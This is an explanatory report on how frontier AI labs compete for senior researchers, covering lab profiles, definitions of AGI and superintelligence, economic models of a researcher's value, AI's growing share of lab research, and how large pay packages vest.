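# How frontier AI labs compete for top researchers and why they found AGI and superintelligence teams

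## The labs, the researchers and the teams

Frontier labs are companies, or divisions of companies, that train the most capable AI models, or models close to them. They compete for a small group of senior researchers who have led the development of such a model or made key decisions in it. Several have also set up separate teams whose stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field.

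The competition is older than today's chatbots, but it became far more expensive in June 2025, when Meta, the owner of Facebook, brought in Alexandr Wang from the data company Scale AI and began offering some researchers nine-figure packages. A year later, Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer* listed Andrej Karpathy, Noam Shazeer, John Jumper and Barret Zoph among the well-known researchers who had just changed employers. Shazeer and Jumper left Google in the same week. Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer design used in almost all large language models, went to OpenAI. Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using AI to predict protein structures, went to Anthropic.

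### The labs

In December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the gaps between them are small. In November, the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, but trailed it by three points on the scale of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A researcher who wants to work on a leading model can therefore choose among employers that differ in what else they can offer.

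- Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, offers a leading model, a stated focus on safety and, since its stock market listing in November 2026, shares with a public price.
- OpenAI offers a comparable model and a mission built around AGI. It had confidentially filed for a listing of its own by June 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026).
- Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, offers the company's own chips and data centres and an enormous audience. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the Gemini app at more than 950 million monthly users in an August 2026 memo that appears in The Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*.
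- Meta has competed above all on pay.
- Microsoft offers the chance to shape a model programme while it is still young. Ali Farhadi, who leads the company's Superintelligence team, spoke of a long-term mission of self-sufficiency in an interview with Foley (2026), in *Superintelligence leader Ali Farhadi points company toward AI self-sufficiency*.
- Amazon offers its cloud business and chips of its own design.
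- xAI, Elon Musk's lab, offers very large computing clusters.
- The leading Chinese labs, among them Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, offer work near the frontier without a move abroad. Several of them publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can run and study the result.
- Start-ups founded by well-known researchers offer freedom from product deadlines and a large early stake. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, described one such company, led by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, giving the title of cofounder to six people at once.

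In *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 research-led labs founded within two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. Most of these start-ups compete with Google or OpenAI for people long before they compete for customers.

Microsoft is a borderline frontier lab. In June 2026 it presented its first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, and said that people in its internal blind comparisons preferred it to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. The Decoder's *Microsoft tops Google in image generation while playing catch-up on reasoning* reports that the published benchmarks put it about level with DeepSeek V3.2, an older Chinese model. Microsoft has the money and computing power for a frontier model but doesn't have one, and hiring experienced researchers is one of the few ways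 it can spend money to close the gap.

### What a senior researcher does

A large language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a computing cluster feeds the network trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjusts the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Later stages train it to follow instructions, reason at length and use software. Senior researchers make the decisions that determine how this training goes, and make most of them before anyone can see the finished model.

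Some decisions concern data, including which text to use, how strictly to filter it, and how much code and mathematics to mix in. These choices involve trade-offs. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said that his company trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's output. Microsoft gave up a cheap way to improve the model in exchange for not relying on its rivals' models.

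The training run itself needs a plan. A common rule of thumb puts the computation at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters in use for each token and D the number of tokens. MAI-Thinking-1 has a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active at a time. Training a model of that kind on, say, 20 trillion tokens would take about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The same budget would also pay for a model with twice the active parameters and half the text, and the rule is silent on which would turn out better. To find out, researchers train a series of much smaller models, plot how the prediction error falls as computation grows, and extend the curve to the size they intend to build. The full run can occupy a cluster for months, so a lab rarely gets to repeat it because someone misread the curve.

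Researchers spend most of their day on experiments. They change one thing, such as how the network routes information or the order of its training data, keep everything else fixed and compare the results. Many changes that help a small model don't help a large one. Someone has to judge which changes to test on larger models, because each test uses chips that another test could have used.

Halfway through a training run, the prediction error may suddenly jump. The cause could be a batch of corrupted text, adjustments that are too large, rounding errors in the arithmetic or a single faulty chip, and these can look much alike on a graph. Each needs a different repair: the team may skip the batch, reduce the size of the adjustments, change the number format, or replace the chip and restart from an earlier saved copy. A wrong guess wastes days of work on a very expensive machine, and someone who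 has watched several large runs go wrong will usually guess better than someone who has only read about them.

In ordinary machine-learning engineering, the engineer takes a method that already works and adapts it to a particular purpose. This includes preparing a firm's data, adapting an existing model to it, keeping the service fast and cheap, and watching for errors. Microsoft's Frontier Tuning, which lets customers adapt its models to their own workflows, is a tool for this kind of job. The work can be hard, but the engineer, unlike a researcher planning a new frontier model, generally knows that a solution exists and can check the result against a specification.

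At the top of the field, the distinction between researchers and engineers is less clear. Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat became known at Google for MapReduce, BigTable and Spanner, systems for storing and processing data across thousands of machines, and Dean later became a technical co-lead of Gemini. Spreading one training run over tens of thousands of chips is the same type of problem, so labs compete as hard for some people with systems engineering backgrounds as they do for inventors of new algorithms.

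Machines may also take over part of the job. In August 2026 Dean and Ghemawat left Google with two colleagues, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, to found Discovery Loop, a company that intends to automate large-scale machine-learning experiments from hypothesis to analysis. Vinyals said of today's models that coming up with new ideas to try is "not something that currently they're super strong at" (*Meet Discovery Loop, AI startup launched by Google DeepMind’s top researchers*, The Indian Express, 2026). If Vinyals is right, machines will run experiments before they can choose which ones to run, and making that choice is much of what labs pay senior researchers to do.

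### What the companies mean by AGI and superintelligence

The industry has no shared definition of AGI, and OpenAI itself has published two. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The Charter's definition is economic and requires autonomy, so a system that reasoned better than any expert but needed a person to set up and check each step might meet only the second definition. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive used both "AGI" and "superintelligence" in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) without defining either.

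Usage elsewhere is just as loose. In *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*, Goldman (2025) says AGI commonly means a system about as intelligent as an individual person. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's best-known AI scientist, avoided the term and preferred "advanced machine intelligence". The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist* quotes Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, telling colleagues in August 2026 that AGI was "close at hand". How bold that forecast is depends a good deal on which definition the listener uses.

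Definitions of superintelligence vary even more. Goldman describes it as AI that could surpass the collective intelligence of humanity. Singh sets a much lower bar, requiring only that AI surpass human abilities across a broad range of tasks. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, a November 2026 post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute, Hammond uses the word for persistent, goal-directed agents that beat human experts along multiple dimensions, even if they are not yet fully superior. Some systems could meet Hammond's description while falling far short of Goldman's.

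Microsoft uses a qualified term, "humanist superintelligence". In TechRadar's *‘We need an AI that places humanity first’*, Suleyman explained that the company designs its AI "to serve humans, not replace them". The qualifier describes the AI's purpose but doesn't specify how capable it must be. OpenAI's leaders have begun to treat superintelligence as a matter of degree, with levels at which a lab could stop. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Greg Brockman want labs to agree on limits to how smart it may get, with safeguards in place before each increase.

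A recruit who joins a "superintelligence team" has thus learned what its managers hope for, and rather little about what they plan to build.

### Companies, divisions and teams

The terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" appear in the names and mission statements of very different organisations. OpenAI is a company founded to build AGI. Its Charter commits it to attempt this directly, so in principle all its employees share the aim, including sales staff.

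Google DeepMind also pursues AGI, but it is a research division of a corporation that earns most of its revenue from advertising, and its head reports to Google's chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu has led the division since August 2026, with duties ranging from long-term research to the Gemini app.

Microsoft's Superintelligence team is a core team within the company's wider AI organisation. Farhadi's group focuses on building models, while far larger parts of Microsoft continue to sell office software and cloud services regardless of what the group achieves. The team is a clear example of a dedicated team, which is a unit with its own leader, staff and budget whose stated aim is AGI or superintelligence.

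OpenAI's former Superalignment team had a name similar to those of the superintelligence teams, but it studied how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. Other researchers at OpenAI worked on building such systems.

Names are a poor guide to a group's size or work. Meta Superintelligence Labs is a division rather than a single team. When Meta created it in 2025, it included the company's long-standing research lab, its language-model developers and several product groups. Hammond's Super Intelligence Team writes policy and trains no frontier models.

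### Before 2025

Hassabis and his partners founded DeepMind in 2010, when few companies would admit to working on general intelligence. They sold it to Google in 2014 for an estimated $650 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset*. Google already had another group, Google Brain, which Quoc Le had helped found, and it hired researchers informally. Vinyals joined in 2013 after "a quick email exchange" with Dean, according to his farewell note, quoted in Constantin's *Google DeepMind shakeup* (2026).

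Facebook entered the same market in 2013, when LeCun set up the lab that became known as FAIR. It attracted scientists with open research. They published their results and gave away tools, including PyTorch, a programming framework that much of the field still uses. Goldman points out that FAIR never claimed to be pursuing superintelligence. For most of the following decade, a company could recruit excellent researchers without promising to pursue it.

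Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Sutskever came from Google. A nonprofit has no shares to give, so to recruit people the founders had to rely more on the mission and on who else had agreed to join. They did not get everyone they wanted. When Noam Shazeer joined in June 2026, Altman wrote that he had hoped to work with him since OpenAI's first day and that it had "only" taken ten years, a comment that 钛媒体 reproduces in Chinese.

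The Charter followed in April 2018, according to The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence AGI's effect on society, and that safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This gave a lab whose purpose was safety a reason to hire the strongest builders it could find. OpenAI also worried that a late race to AGI would leave no time for precautions, and promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI also warned that it expected to publish less of its research over time.

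Google had the strongest position in these years but did not always use it. Shazeer and seven co-authors published the transformer design in 2017. By 2021 Shazeer had also built a chatbot at Google with Daniel De Freitas. When Google declined to release it, Shazeer left to start Character.AI. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which uses the transformer design, and it became a huge success.

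After that, large companies needed the same researchers for their next product as well as for their reputation. Mark Zuckerberg rebuilt Meta around generative AI and released the Llama models in 2023 and 2024. In 2023, Pichai merged Google Brain and DeepMind, which had worked on similar problems under one owner, into one division. Established firms also began to hire the leaders of start-ups through deals that stopped short of buying the whole company. Microsoft hired Suleyman from Inflection this way, Amazon recruited from Adept, and Google rehired Shazeer from Character.AI. Goldman notes that antitrust regulators find such deals harder to block than acquisitions.

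Meta was losing staff despite its spending. Three of its leading AI researchers left in 2024 to found the start-up Yutori. That same year, the software engineer Boris Cherny moved from Meta to Anthropic, where he created Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

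## Why a small number of researchers are worth so much to a lab

A frontier lab spends billions of dollars a year on computing power, or compute, and its senior researchers decide how to use much of it. When one of them finds a way to train an equally good model with slightly less compute, the lab saves on every chip that runs the new method. Even an extraordinarily high salary can therefore be small compared with what the lab spends on compute.

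### A rough formula

A simple estimate of what a researcher is worth to a lab in one year is

V ≈ B × g

where B is the compute budget that the researcher influences and g is the efficiency gain that he or she adds over the next-best person the lab could have hired. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute, and one researcher's decisions make it 1% more productive than the next-best candidate's would have. The lab gets about $100 million of extra work out of the same chips. These numbers are only illustrative. Labs don't publish g for their staff, and probably none could measure it.

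A researcher who makes a lab's compute 1% more productive is worth $10 million to a lab with $1 billion of compute and $100 million to a lab with $10 billion. At the larger lab, a 0.1% gain is worth $10 million, and a specialist who influences only $500 million of experiments would have to make them 20% more productive to be worth $100 million. Rich labs can therefore outbid poorer ones for the same person without overpaying. A lab that doubles its compute budget has a reason to raise its offers, even if the candidates are no better than last year's.

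A researcher's value to a lab depends largely on how much more they contribute than the next-best hire would. Good ideas in machine learning often occur to several people. If a colleague would have found the same improvement three months later, the lab has gained three months' use of it, which is worth $25 million in the example.

Researchers also save money by preventing failed experiments. Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* puts the compute cost of one full experiment on a large model at tens of millions of yuan, and sometimes at more than 100 million (roughly $14 million). If an experienced researcher lowers the chance of failure from 30% to 20%, the lab saves an average of 10 million yuan on each 100-million-yuan experiment.

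The two inputs are not independent, because many algorithmic improvements do little in small training runs but much more in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. In its example, mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. If many ideas behave like this, g rises with the budget, and a researcher who is worth a fortune to Google may be worth far less to a start-up.

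### Why pay can differ from value

V is roughly the largest premium a lab should pay for a researcher over the cost of the next-best hire. The actual price depends on the other bidders. Suppose only two labs want the researcher in the example, one with $10 billion of compute and the other with $4 billion. The smaller lab will stop bidding at about $40 million, so the larger one can win by paying slightly more and keep most of the benefit. If a third lab with $9 billion joins, the researcher is no better than before, but the price rises to about $90 million.

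Researchers also care about things other than money, and sometimes accept less than the market would pay. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, then a professor in Toronto, and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, an image-recognition program that beat its competitors by a wide margin. They formed a company with no product and no other staff, and Hinton invited Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind to bid for it. The offers had reached $44 million when the three ended the auction, according to 이 in *연구실서 빅테크로… 기업에 쏠리는 AI 인재·연산자원*. They could have held out for more, but they wanted to work at Google.

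*The Economics of Superstars* (Sherwin Rosen, 1981) explains why a few performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. Audiences don't accept several mediocre concerts in place of an excellent one, and recordings and broadcasts let a performer reach far more people with little extra effort. When both conditions hold, small differences in talent produce very large differences in income. A training method resembles a recording, since a lab can use it on 100,000 chips almost as easily as on 1,000. The first condition is less certain to hold in a lab, because ten researchers who each find an improvement of 0.1% may do as much good as one who finds 1%.

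Pay records up to 2021 fit Rosen's pattern fairly well. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to US Census employment data and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. In industry, annual pay at the 99th percentile rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. Average industry pay rose much less, from about $120,000 in the first decade to $158,000 in the second for men, and from $88,000 to $113,000 for women. The gap between top industry pay and top university pay grew by 400% in AI, compared with 75% among scientists in general.

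The pay records include shares that employees had already received, so some of the increase in pay may reflect rising share prices at technology companies. The records also end before ChatGPT's release, so they don't cover the effect of the 2025 bidding on pay.

The winning bidder also risks overpaying. Labs have to guess how good a researcher will be in a new job, and the lab with the most optimistic guess tends to win. Economists call this the winner's curse. Three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described it in 1971, after oil companies had made disappointing returns on offshore drilling rights won at auction.

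Suppose a researcher is worth $100 million to any of five labs, and each lab's guess at that value is equally likely to fall anywhere between $50 million and $150 million. If every lab bids up to its own guess, the bidding stops when the second-highest bidder drops out. The winner then pays about $117 million on average, or $17 million more than the researcher is worth. With ten labs the average price is about $132 million, and with only two it is about $83 million. A lab should therefore bid more cautiously as more rivals join in, which is difficult if it is afraid of falling behind.

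A researcher's current employer knows more about the researcher's ability than any outsider does. It can match offers for people it values and let others leave, so a rival that hires someone easily may have offered more than the employer thought that person was worth.

Some bidders also care about what a competitor loses. An unnamed employee of a large Chinese company told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr that the company had identified a competitor's ten most important people and approached all of them. If they wouldn't join, the employee said, it tried to persuade them to found start-ups and offered to help them find investors. Such a company may rationally pay more than V, because hiring a researcher also hurts its rival.

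### How many such people exist

The best-known estimates of how many such researchers there are come from recruiters. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo quotes Aaron Sines, who leads AI recruitment at the agency Razoroo, as saying that 1,000 people in the world, or 2,000 at most, can both develop and deploy a foundation model. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. A headhunter whom Wallstreetcn calls York counted about 200 people in China who could lead a large pretraining project. A ByteDance recruiter told 36Kr that the company's list of core researchers to approach in 2024 had a few hundred names.

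Sines's figure covers people with hands-on experience building these models, while York's covers only those who could be in charge. Neither headhunter explained how they reached their figure, and both work in a business that benefits when clients believe talent is scarce. The figures are best read as informed guesses at the order of magnitude.

The number of these researchers is probably small, because people learn to manage a training run on 10,000 or more chips by working on one, and few companies can afford such a run. Within those companies, only a handful of people make the main decisions. In the wider labour market, Bain & Company forecasts that US employers will need more than 1.3 million AI workers in 2027 and find fewer than 645,000, a forecast Segye Ilbo also reports. Universities and retraining courses can help reduce that shortage, but they have no frontier training runs for their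 students to practise on.

Supply also affects g. If 2,000 people in China could lead a pretraining project instead of 200, the next-best candidate would probably be closer to the best, and each of them would be worth less to an employer. The labs train new senior researchers whenever they let junior colleagues make decisions in a large run. Some of these researchers leave to start companies, which take up part of this added supply.

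### From universities to labs

Labs have also drawn heavily on universities. Akcigit and colleagues found that 68% of the AI researchers they followed worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001. The share of academic AI researchers leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% in about 2010 to 3.4% in the early 2020s, and about 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later. After 2017, when the transformer paper was published, moves by researchers under 40 to large, long-established companies increased by almost half, while their moves to other firms stayed flat.

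Professors are a small part of this flow, but they matter because they train other researchers. Gofman and Jin found that 211 AI professors left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded start-ups.

*Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026) reports that a more recent count by The Atlantic found more than 80 current and former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, and that observers consider the number too low. 钟 (2026) writes in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* that the four companies hired these professors away from US universities over the past few years. The total is a poor measure of the supply of people who can build models, because Anthropic's recruits included an economist, a theoretical physicist and a philosopher as well as the head of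 electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley.

Higher pay is an obvious reason to leave academia for industry. Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left with similar researchers who changed jobs within academia, and found that leaving raised their pay by 63%. Top university pay rose by only about 30% in two decades, from $301,000 to $392,000. The formula above helps explain why universities don't match industry offers. A professor who is slightly better than the next candidate may write better papers and teach better courses, but has no $10 billion cluster to multiply the difference. In *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Schneier on Security), Sanders and Schneier argue that universities shouldn't try to match the offers, because science needs a broad range of researchers who can thrive at every level.

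Some researchers once avoided choosing between a university and a company by working for both. Professors disagree about whether this has become rarer. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) cites a New York University professor who believes it has, because of intense competition for talent.

The move to industry also changes what other people can learn from a researcher's work. Akcigit and colleagues found that three years after leaving academia, researchers published about 65% fewer papers a year than those who had stayed, and obtained about 530% more patents. The patent increase is smaller than it looks because most had few patents to begin with. The fall in papers probably makes hiring more attractive, since a competitor that can't read about a lab's methods has more reason to hire someone who worked there.

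### How much depends on individuals

The formula assumes that one person can make a measurable difference to a lab with thousands of employees. The best general evidence for this is the importance of algorithms. Anthropic's chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made a similar point the same day, saying that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outsiders generally overestimate the compute involved (ITHome, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*).

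*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the field gains 1% roughly every two days. A lab can't rely on reading about these improvements if its rivals keep theirs secret, so it needs researchers who can find them. If one lab had to make the whole sixfold gain by itself, with 200 senior researchers contributing equally, each would add about 0.9% a year. The 1% in the worked example therefore looks generous but possible. A lab that lost an average researcher would keep most of that person's contribution, because a replacement would find many of the same improvements. To be worth 1% more than the next-best hire, a researcher would have to be well above average.

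Progress in algorithms itself depends partly on compute. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the two statements are compatible because researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work. DeepSeek is the usual example of a lab that made up for limited hardware with clever design. The final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million on more powerful chips. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* points out that DeepSeek's most useful innovations worked best at large scale, so with a much smaller cluster the same researchers might not have noticed how good their ideas were.

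The history of AlexNet can support either the view that individual researchers matter or the view that others would soon have done the same work. Three people with a university lab's resources won an international competition with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, and changed the direction of the field. Few cases show the importance of individuals more clearly. But the large image collection they used had been available only since 2009, and graphics chips had only recently become fast enough to train such a network. Others could have combined the two a year or two later, though a lead of that length would still have been worth a great deal to a company.

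Credit becomes harder to assign as projects grow. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, states that its eight authors contributed equally and are listed in random order. Suppose two researchers together produce a gain worth $200 million that neither could have produced alone. If either had left before the work was done, the lab would have lost the whole gain, so each can claim to be worth $200 million. A lab that accepted both claims would pay $400 million for a $200 million gain. If instead either researcher could have produced the gain alone, the lab would have lost nothing if one of them had left.

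ByteDance tries to avoid depending on individual researchers. An employee told 36Kr, in the article that Wallstreetcn carried, that its model division, Seed, keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that one can take over if a competitor hires all of the other. This is evidence that a rich company can make individuals replaceable, but it also shows that ByteDance takes the risk of losing them seriously enough to employ a second expensive team largely as insurance.

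Individual moves provide weaker evidence. Wallstreetcn credits Zhou Chang, who had been in charge of multimodal pretraining at Alibaba (training models that handle images, sound or video as well as text), with a quick breakthrough at ByteDance after moving there in 2024. But ByteDance was also spending heavily on compute and other researchers then, so we can't tell how much of the breakthrough was due to Zhou.

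### When AI does part of the research

All of this assumes that people do the research, which is less true at the labs every month. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the company's October securities filing put the share for September above 90%. Because writing code is only part of the work, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an estimate of how much of the research Claude leads. AI "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, but it did none of the work without human involvement.

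Economists would expect one of two effects on researchers' value. If AI is a substitute for top researchers, labs need them less and their pay should eventually fall. If it is a complement, each researcher can direct more work, so good judgement becomes more valuable. A formula by Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses to analyse Anthropic, makes the difference easier to see:

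progress ∝ L^0.55 × K^0.45

Here L is research labour, whether human or AI, and K is the compute available for experiments. If AI makes L ten times larger while K stays the same, an extra unit of labour contributes about 65% less than before, because so many researchers are sharing the same chips. The contribution of a person whose work is interchangeable with the AI's would fall by the same amount. If compute also grows tenfold, an extra unit of labour contributes as much as before.

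Now suppose the best researchers instead supply the judgement that determines how well everyone else's labour and compute are used. We can represent this judgement as a third quantity, J, that multiplies the whole right-hand side. The same tenfold increase in L then makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and a 1% improvement in J adds about 3.5 times as much to the rate of progress as it did before the increase. So the answer depends mostly on whether AI can supply this judgement.

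Anthropic's evidence so far suggests that AI is much better at carrying out research than at directing it. In one of the company's standard tests, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster in April 2026, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic says that people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. It also notes that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses compute. This makes AI more likely to complement top researchers than to replace them, because a lab that doesn't have enough compute to run every experiment its agents propose needs someone to choose among them.

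Claude may also be learning to choose what to do next in research. Anthropic's researchers collected 129 moments in which a colleague had led a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked different models what they would have done next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time the following April. The researchers picked only moments when a person had gone wrong, so the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement overall, and the improvement over five months is more informative than either percentage.

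Anthropic's more basic argument for substitution is that brilliant ideas are rare and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI can already do much of the work that labs now pay people for. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could produce the rare ideas too. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki discusses AI's growing contribution to its own development, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports the forecast of an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027". Pachocki argues that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and that a model might find many of them in quick succession, as OpenAI's models have recently done in mathematics. However, OpenAI attributes the acceleration it saw in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in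 research and compute, and only partly to automation.

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent more than two months with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI. Staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish summarizes the findings by saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

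These findings fit complementarity for now, but outsiders can't check them properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Tadepalli disputes the 80% figure, arguing that a lab whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, and that AI's share of the speed-up falls below half after accounting for this. METR, however, was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. If Tadepalli is right, labs are already making the adjustment that keeps human labour valuable in Greenblatt's formula.

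Hiring is ambiguous evidence of whether AI complements top researchers or replaces them. Competition for well-known researchers remained intense in 2026 while Claude's share of Anthropic's research was rising, as one would expect if AI and top researchers were complements. But researchers who expect to become replaceable also have a reason to sell their skills while they can. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some do worry their bargaining power will shrink as AI takes over more of model development. The length of contracts may be a better test than the size of offers, because a lab that expected AI to replace its best researchers within two years would pay them a great deal for those two years but commit to as little as possible after that.

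## How labs recruit senior researchers: pay, computing power and purpose

Senior researchers rarely apply for jobs. Labs usually approach them first, often when they have no plans to leave, and then have to offer enough to make a move worthwhile. Outsiders hear most about the pay, but researchers also care how much computing power they will have, who they will work with and what the company intends to build.

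### From first contact to decision

One recruiter estimates that only one or two thousand people can build a foundation model, which is few enough for a lab to list the ones it wants by name. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly kept a "literal list" of candidates for Meta Superintelligence Labs, as Lutz wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (2025). By June 2025 he was personally inviting researchers from other companies to his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe to discuss offers, according to Bloomberg reporting that Shibu summarised in *Meta Is Reportedly Offering Up to Nine-Figure Pay for Researchers* (2025). Bloomberg also reported that he was rearranging the desks at Meta's headquarters so that the new team would sit near him. A chief executive can promise things that a recruiter can't, such as a share of the company's chips, and can raise an offer without asking anyone.

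Labs also recruit through former colleagues, so a lab that loses one researcher may soon lose several. A large research paper may have dozens of authors, and the people who worked on it know which of them made the important decisions. They can also tell a candidate what the new employer is like. *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar* (Renbarger and Weber, 2026) reports that the researcher Sam Schoenholz went with Barret Zoph and Luke Metz when they returned to OpenAI in January 2026 from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up Zoph and Metz had helped to found, and that others were considering the same move.

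SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles, found that 9.2% of employees at six AI labs worked in human resources or recruiting, a higher share than at the large technology companies.

Some offers expire within days. A short deadline pressures the candidate and can save the bidder money. In the earlier auction example, a third bidder raised the price by about $50 million. The researcher may lose that money if the first offer expires before the third lab can prepare its own.

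A researcher's current employer can keep them by matching a rival's offer, but this gives their colleagues a reason to seek outside offers too. If a rival offers $50 million to one of a lab's ten equally good researchers, matching it costs the lab $50 million at first, but the total may reach $500 million once the other nine find out.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers in 2025. He argued on the Big Technology Podcast that matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached, as OODA Loop reports. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), he was prepared to let people leave if OpenAI or Google DeepMind offered more. Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles* cites reports that many of the employees Meta approached stayed. Such a policy carries little risk when staff have other reasons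 to stay, but could otherwise ruin a lab.

### What a pay package contains

Reports of a "$100 million offer" rarely explain what the researcher would have to do to receive the money. Consider an invented offer of $100 million over four years from a company whose shares trade on a stock market:

- Salary makes up $4 million, at $1 million a year.
- A signing bonus adds $10 million in cash on the first day. The researcher must repay all of it on leaving within a year.
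- Replacement shares add $16 million. People who change jobs usually forfeit shares that their old employer had promised but not yet handed over, and the new employer makes up for the loss. These shares arrive in eight equal quarterly instalments.
- New shares add $60 million and vest over four years. Vesting is the schedule by which promised shares become the employee's own. Nothing vests before the first anniversary, a delay known as a cliff. A quarter of the shares vest on that day, and the rest follow in equal quarterly instalments.
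- Performance shares add the last $10 million. They vest after four years if the team's models reach agreed targets.

The company fixes the number of shares on the day of signing, so their value rises and falls with the share price. The table shows what the researcher would have received, before tax, by the time they leave. The last row applies if the team reaches its targets.

| Time of leaving | Share price unchanged | Share price halves soon after signing |
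|---|---|---|
| 11 months | $6.9 million | $3.9 million |
| 12 months | $34 million | $22.5 million |
| Two years | $58 million | $35 million |
| Four years | $100 million | $57 million |

If the researcher leaves after 11 months, they keep only the salary to date and three instalments of replacement shares. Staying one more month would add $27 million, because they would then keep the signing bonus and the first $15 million of new shares would vest.

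Even the $100 million overstates the gain from moving, because the replacement shares only restore what the researcher already had. If the old job would also have paid $8 million a year, the gain over four years is $52 million. A researcher who left the new job after 11 months would have been about $6.4 million better off staying in the old one.

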